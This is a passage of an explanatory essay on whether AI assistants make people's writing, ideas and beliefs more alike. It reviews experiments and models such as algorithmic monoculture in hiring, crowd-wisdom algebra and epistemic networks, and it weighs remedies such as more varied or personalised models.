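Burtch argues that people converge on whatever they leave to the model. A contestant may tell an assistant which algorithm to use but say nothing about the seed, the variable names or how to load the data, so the assistant uses its defaults. This fits the changes in the contestants' code, where variable names, data loading and plotting became more alike but calls to machine-learning algorithms did not. Burtch's explanation also implies that ideas will converge wherever people leave them to the model. Kaggle contestants have good reason not to do that, because they are trying to beat one another.

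### What if people leave the ideas to the model?

In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) found a case in which variety recovered in wording but not at a deeper level. In two trials, 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote sales pitches for a camera, half of them with access to GPT-5-mini. Of the story writers with access, 91% asked it for at least one complete draft.

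The first AI drafts were very alike, and many opened with some version of "I woke up". People then edited them heavily. The finished stories were about as varied in wording as stories people had written alone, but more alike on most of the embedding measures. This is the reverse of the pattern on Kaggle, and Burtch's account can probably explain both. Kaggle contestants choose the method and leave the phrasing to the assistant, whereas many of these writers took a whole draft from the assistant and reworded it. They had first spent up to five minutes planning a story without AI, so they did not leave everything to it.

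Jo and Raghavan also varied what people could earn a bonus for. Among those with AI, rewarding originality instead of quality made the pitches more varied on six of seven embedding measures, though still less varied than pitches written without AI. For the stories, the difference was mostly in the same direction but not statistically significant. Most earlier experiments gave people little reason to stand out, so they may overstate how much AI makes writing alike when people do have a reason, as with a college application or a novel.

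Experiments on idea generation give the clearest evidence that ideas can converge. In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without AI on creative tasks, counting only loss of variety in meaning. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same 61 results, reports an average effect of $d = 0.334$, so a typical AI-assisted piece is more similar to its peers than about 63% of unaided pieces are to theirs.

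The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, rather than do an open-ended task, such as listing uses for a paperclip (Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*). The few studies of work outside the laboratory, such as essays from before and after AI tools became common, also showed a small effect.

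An earlier review, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), estimated the loss in the diversity of ideas at 0.86 standard deviations, more than twice the later review's estimate. The later review could draw on research up to early 2026, which is a reason to prefer its figure, but the size of the gap suggests that the result depends heavily on which tasks and measures a reviewer includes.

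### Whose style do people converge on?

When a group's writing becomes more alike, it can move toward the group's average or toward the habits of some members. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested which happens with AI suggestions, using 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Everyone wrote in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, then wrote an email asking their boss for leave. About half had autocomplete from GPT-4o, which was not instructed to favour either country.

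The assistant's most common suggestions included pizza and sushi for food, and Christmas for festivals. It supplied 53% of the Indian participants' text and 42% of the Americans'. Essays became more alike within each country, and the Indian participants also wrote more like Americans. Some of them described Indian food and festivals as a Western visitor might.

Only 24 Indian participants wrote without AI, a small group for comparison. They also used an international online work platform and may have been more familiar with American culture than most Indians, which would make the study understate the effect. In the researchers' own trials, GPT-4o switched to Indian suggestions once the preceding text had an Indian context. Its Western defaults therefore matter most when people let it make the first choice, as Kaggle contestants did with the number 42. Padmakumar and He recruited only native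 English speakers, as did Abdulhai and colleagues, so neither experiment could have detected this kind of convergence.

Sourati and colleagues found a similar tilt among Americans. They trained software to guess the age, sex and party of members of Congress from their speeches. After a language model rewrote the speeches, the software was less accurate, and it tended to err by guessing that speakers were older, male or Democratic.

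### Where experiments and field data disagree

Experiments and field data agree most closely about wording. In the experiments, wording became more uniform when models supplied it, and contest code and online writing have both become more uniform since ChatGPT's release. The field data are weaker evidence of cause because much else changed after 2022, but the timing and the links with AI use are what we would expect if the experiments are right.

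The findings about ideas conflict. People in experiments on defined problems come up with more similar ideas when they use AI, while Burtch's contestants kept their approaches varied. The contestants had a prize to win and a leaderboard that showed when an approach was failing, both of which volunteers in short experiments usually lack. Nobody has yet run a study like Burtch's on ordinary work, such as reports, lesson plans or letters to a council, where people may care less about being different.

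Studies also conflict on whether an assistant changes the words people choose for themselves. Padmakumar and He found no sign of this within a session, but Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, found that it does happen. In 824,634 podcast episodes screened for unscripted speech, words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common after its release. In an experiment with 496 people, participants picked up a chatbot's words from a brief conversation and kept using them after an unrelated task.

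The two results may be compatible. Padmakumar and He compared how heavily writers repeated their most common words and phrases, not which words those were, so a writer who swapped one favourite word for another would have scored the same. De Rooij and Biskjaer also report tentative signs that people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using AI. But more frequent use of "delve" is a change in average usage, which could increase or reduce variety. It adds to the differences between speakers while only some of them have picked the word up, and reduces those differences only if it replaces the various words they used before.

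## Would a society be worse off if its members' views converged?

Wording has converged more clearly than ideas have, and neither change is necessarily harmful. A million people may be better off if they all believe the same true thing. Showing that convergence harms a group requires explaining how the lost variety helped it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) did this for hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, using a mathematical model in which two firms make worse choices after both adopt a better tool.

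### Two firms and one algorithm

Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms but which neither can see. A firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or buy a ranking from an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the two staffs make their mistakes independently. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

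Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the staff are, there is some more accurate algorithm with an awkward property. Each firm does better by adopting it whatever the other firm does, yet the two firms together would hire better people if both relied on their staff. The proof needs two conditions:

- When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either ranking is on average better than the second choice in that ranking.
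- The firm that hires second does better if its rival chose with a less accurate ranking.

The first condition explains why an independent ranking is useful. If the firm that hires second shares its rival's ranking, it always gets the runner-up. If it instead has its own, equally accurate ranking, it still gets a runner-up when the two rankings agree on the best candidate, and on average does no better or worse than with a shared ranking. When they disagree, it gets its own first choice, which is better on average than a runner-up. Kleinberg and Raghavan use the same reasoning to argue that a committee with two posts to fill should make one hire, then meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates afresh.

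In a small example, three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. The probability of a ranking is proportional to $q$ raised to the number of pairs it puts in the wrong order, so a smaller $q$ means a more accurate ranking. If $q$ is 0.5 for the staff and 0.46 for the algorithm, the staff rank the best candidate first 57.1% of the time and the algorithm 59.8%. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

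| | Rival uses its staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its staff | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it. Each then averages 1.236 instead of 1.241, and the total value hired falls from 2.483 to 2.472. Whichever firm hires first gains from the algorithm's accuracy, averaging 1.472 instead of 1.429, but the firm that hires second loses more, averaging 1.000 instead of 1.054.

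This loss is under half a percent, and in this example it occurs only when the algorithm's accuracy is in a narrow range. If the algorithm ranked the best candidate first more than about 60.5% of the time, two firms sharing it would hire better people than two firms using their staff's rankings. If it did so less than about 59.3% of the time, a firm whose rival had adopted it would do better to keep its own ranking.

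Losses can be larger in other cases, but they have a limit. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) studied outcomes in which no firm could gain by changing only its own choice. They found that the best total a group of firms could reach is at most twice the worst total among these outcomes, for any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings. In the example above, the best total is about 2.51, reached when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its staff. This is only 1.4% more than when both use the algorithm.

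The researchers find the limit reassuring, though it still allows a group to lose half of what it could have had. The limit holds only if the rankings are more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. Otherwise the loss can be arbitrarily large, so the guarantee does not cover a shared source with a severe bias.

### Do beliefs work like job candidates?

In the hiring model, the firm that hires second loses out because it can't hire the person its rival has already taken. But any number of people can hold the same belief. If one person learns from an assistant that a vaccine is safe, the next person can believe it too. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect harm when people simply come to share an opinion. It is more relevant when people compete over ideas, as when two laboratories ask the same assistant which problem to work on.

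Writing style is somewhere in between, since anyone can use a phrase, but it makes a writer stand out less as more people use it. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models writers who choose how far to move towards an AI model's style. Moving closer makes their text easier to read, but they give up some of their own voice and become harder to tell apart. Each writer considers their own loss of distinctiveness but ignores that their choice makes others stand out less too.

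Suppose every writer gives legibility a weight of 1.5, and their own voice and their distinctiveness a weight of 1 each. In this model, each writer moves a third of the way to the AI's style, although all of them would be better off if nobody moved. The loss of variety here has no general limit comparable to the factor of two in hiring. But if the writers do not care about being distinctive, conforming does no harm.

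### What a crowd loses when everyone copies

A better argument about beliefs comes from the social scientist Scott Page, who popularised a piece of algebra about guesses in his book *The Difference*. If $n$ people make guesses $g_i$ at a true value $T$, and the average guess is $\bar g$, then

$$(\bar g - T)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (g_i - T)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (g_i - \bar g)^2$$

The squared error of a crowd's average guess equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the guesses. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 80 and 130. Their squared errors are 400 and 900, which average 650. The variance is 625, so the crowd's squared error is 25, which matches the average guess of 105 being off by 5. If both people instead copy an adviser who says 90, each is closer to the truth than before, but the variance is zero and the crowd's squared error rises to 100.

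The crowd's error matters when the guesses are pooled, as in a forecast, a betting market or, roughly, an election. If the two people are instead patients working out how much of a medicine to take, each acts alone and both are better off with the adviser. The identity also applies only when there is a true value to compare the guesses with, so it covers how many sixteen-year-olds would vote but not whether they should be allowed to.

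Copying outright is also an extreme case. If each person moves only a fifth of the way to the adviser, their guesses become 82 and 122, and the squared error of their average falls from 25 to 4 because the adviser errs in the opposite direction from the crowd. An adviser who said 110 would pull the average further from the truth.

A sufficiently accurate adviser is worth copying even if doing so removes all variety. In the example, anyone less than 5 away from the truth would beat the crowd. A large crowd is much harder to beat if its members' errors are independent and don't tend to be too high or too low. The average of 100 such people's estimates is typically off by a tenth as much as a single person's, so an adviser would have to be more than ten times as accurate as one person to do better. But real people read the same newspapers and share misconceptions, which averaging does not remove,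 so an assistant without those misconceptions could easily beat the crowd.

### Dissent and the better theory

John Stuart Mill defended disagreement on other grounds in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that an opinion most people reject may be true, or may contain part of the truth that the accepted opinion lacks. Even if the accepted opinion is the whole truth, people who never hear it challenged come to hold it as a prejudice and forget the reasons for it.

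Mill also thought people should hear the other side's case from someone who believes it and will defend it in earnest, not just from their own teachers. An assistant that lists five positions on whether sixteen-year-olds should vote may introduce readers to arguments that are new to them, but it does not meet that standard.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman gave a more mechanical reason for valuing disagreement in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). He simulated researchers choosing between two methods, one of which was better. Each researcher used the method that looked better to them, then updated their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they heard from.

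When researchers all hear from one another, a run of unlucky results can persuade the whole community to drop the better method. Nobody then uses it, so no new results can correct the mistake. When researchers hear from only a few colleagues, some keep trying the better method for longer, so the community takes more time to agree but is more often right. Zollman's real-world example is the theory that bacteria cause peptic ulcers, which most researchers gave up after a large study in 1954 failed to find the bacteria. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s, and it turned out to be correct.

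This works only if the disagreement eventually ends. In Zollman's simulations, researchers who hear little from others and start out very stubborn may hold on to the worse method for too long. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later showed, in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), that hearing less helps only when the problem is hard, for example when the community is small and the two methods are nearly equal. Researchers who all got the same summary of the evidence from an assistant would resemble the fully connected community, and the danger of settling too early on the worse method would be greatest on hard problems.

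### The case that AI threatens this variety

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani bring several of these ideas together in their March 2026 opinion article, *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*. They quote Mill's view that people approach the truth by listening to "persons of every variety of opinion", and they fear that AI is narrowing that variety in language, perspective and ways of reasoning.

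The text that trains language models over-represents well-off, educated English speakers. People adopt the models' patterns and their writing then trains later models, so the narrowing compounds. The article distinguishes this from the influence of books, schools and search engines because an assistant can supply the finished reasoning, while those sources provide material that each reader has to work through and adapt.

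Losing different ways of reasoning could matter most. Sourati and colleagues give the example of children from the Menominee, a Native American people, who often group animals by habitat, while European-American children tend to group them by biological kind. Someone who sorts animals by habitat may notice a threat to a lake that someone else misses.

To show that such differences help groups, the article cites a 2004 paper by Lu Hong and Scott Page. It describes the paper as showing that groups of people who reason differently "consistently outperform" groups of the most able individuals, but the paper's title says only that they "can". In Hong and Page's model, each member searches for a solution until they get stuck, and a colleague with a different method may be able to continue from there. The most able individuals tend to use similar methods, so they get stuck in the same places. This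 is a good reason to value variety on problems of this type, but it doesn't show that varied groups always do better.

Much of the article's evidence about reasoning concerns models, not their users. In one test, GPT-4o took four times as long to learn to classify vehicles by a simple rule with a few exceptions when it was prompted to reason step by step. This shows that one style of reasoning can be a handicap, but not that people are adopting it. Sourati and colleagues say that long-term studies of users' reasoning are lacking. Their strongest evidence about people is that ideas converged in short experiments, and this result may not hold for people with more reason to be original.

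### Gains from agreement, and limits to it

A society should want some convergence. Mill himself wrote that human well-being could almost be measured by the number and importance of the truths that nobody disputes any more. In Luettgau and colleagues' British trials, if researching with chatbots made people's beliefs more alike, it did so by reducing mistaken beliefs.

Disagreement and difference also have drawbacks. Sourati and colleagues accept that too much diversity makes it harder to coordinate and communicate, and that a standard language can reduce prejudice against people who speak a non-standard dialect. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) goes further, arguing that when AI puts the knowledge of each field into a standard form, people can combine it more easily with knowledge from other fields, which is how many innovations arise. This benefit depends on people using AI to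 look for such combinations and not just accepting its default answers.

Alberto Acerbi, a researcher on cultural evolution, replies that cultures may resist uniformity. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023), a broader paper he co-wrote on AI's influence on culture, argues that machines change how new cultural variants arise, how they spread and which ones people keep. An assistant may suggest the same story to a million people, but they still decide whether it is worth retelling.

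Earlier worries about globalisation offer a partial comparison. According to *Institutions and Cultural Diversity*, early mathematical models of social influence implied that a single global culture would be inevitable if everyone were connected. Researchers then looked for processes that could preserve differences, including people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. But *The structure of global cultural networks* reports that there is little quantitative evidence on whether globalisation makes cultures more alike, drives them apart or produces hybrids.

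Competition between groups might also protect variety. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, modelled people who use AI to complement their own work and people who let it replace that work. They are concerned that heavy reliance on AI could reduce variation and slow innovation over generations. If it does, groups that keep producing their own ideas should eventually do better than other groups, which may then copy them. This safeguard would be weak if every group used the same few assistants in the same way. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) raises the related concern that models trained on today's culture could preserve its norms and biases and reproduce them worldwide, but treats the effect on cultural diversity as an open question.

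### Would more models help?

One remedy is to have more models that differ from one another. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested this with small language models. They divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a model and trained each copy on its share. The copies then produced new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled, divided among the copies again and used to retrain them, for ten rounds in all. After each round they measured how well the models predicted genuine Wikipedia text.

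A single model trained on all the data did best at first but deteriorated quickly. A group of four models did best on average over the ten rounds. The group of sixteen started badly because each model had so little training data, but it improved over time. When the researchers used larger models, the single model deteriorated more and the advantage of variety grew. Variety still helped when the researchers replaced a tenth of the machine-written text with original text in every round.

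These results concern the accuracy of models and involved no people. Even the larger models had only about 350 million parameters, while current assistants probably have trillions. The experiment also trained each model on its own part of the data, whereas rival companies train on overlapping text, so one more company may add little variety. Models that particular professions or communities build from their own material would be closer to the experiment.

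Who controls the models matters as well. The literary scholar Ted Underwood (2025) calls human disagreement "a load-bearing part of the system". He argues that if a science agency automated its grant review panels, the system would develop blind spots and need outside criticism. Another AI could provide that criticism, but only if someone independent of the agency built or controlled it.

### Would personal assistants help?

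The other remedy is to give each person an assistant that adapts to them. In Thejaswi and colleagues' model, each writer has a preferred style and moves part of the way from it towards their assistant's style. Let $\lambda$ be the strength of that pull, from 0 to 1, and suppose it is the same for everyone. If all writers share one assistant, the difference between any two of them eventually shrinks to $1-\lambda$ times the difference between their preferred styles. If each has an assistant that learns partly from its own user, the fraction that remains is

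$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\rho\lambda}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the assistant's new training text that comes from its user, with the rest coming from everyone. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a shared assistant halves the differences between writers. A personal assistant with $\rho = 2/3$ preserves three-quarters of them, and one that learns only from its user preserves them all.

The same model casts some doubt on the feedback loop that Sourati and colleagues fear. When everyone felt the same pull from a shared assistant, letting it learn from its users' writing changed the style on which they converged, but the final differences between them were as large as with an assistant that never changed. In the main simulation, where the pull varied from person to person, the feedback reduced variety more than an unchanging assistant did.

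The researchers modelled style, not ideas, and set the strength of the pull themselves instead of estimating it from real writers. Personalisation is also less attractive for ideas than for style. An assistant that writes in its user's voice does no harm to anyone else, but one that tailors its answers to its user's opinions may keep people's views apart by leaving their errors uncorrected. In Page's example, it would tell one person 80 and the other 130. The crowd's average would still be off by only 5, but neither person would have learned anything.
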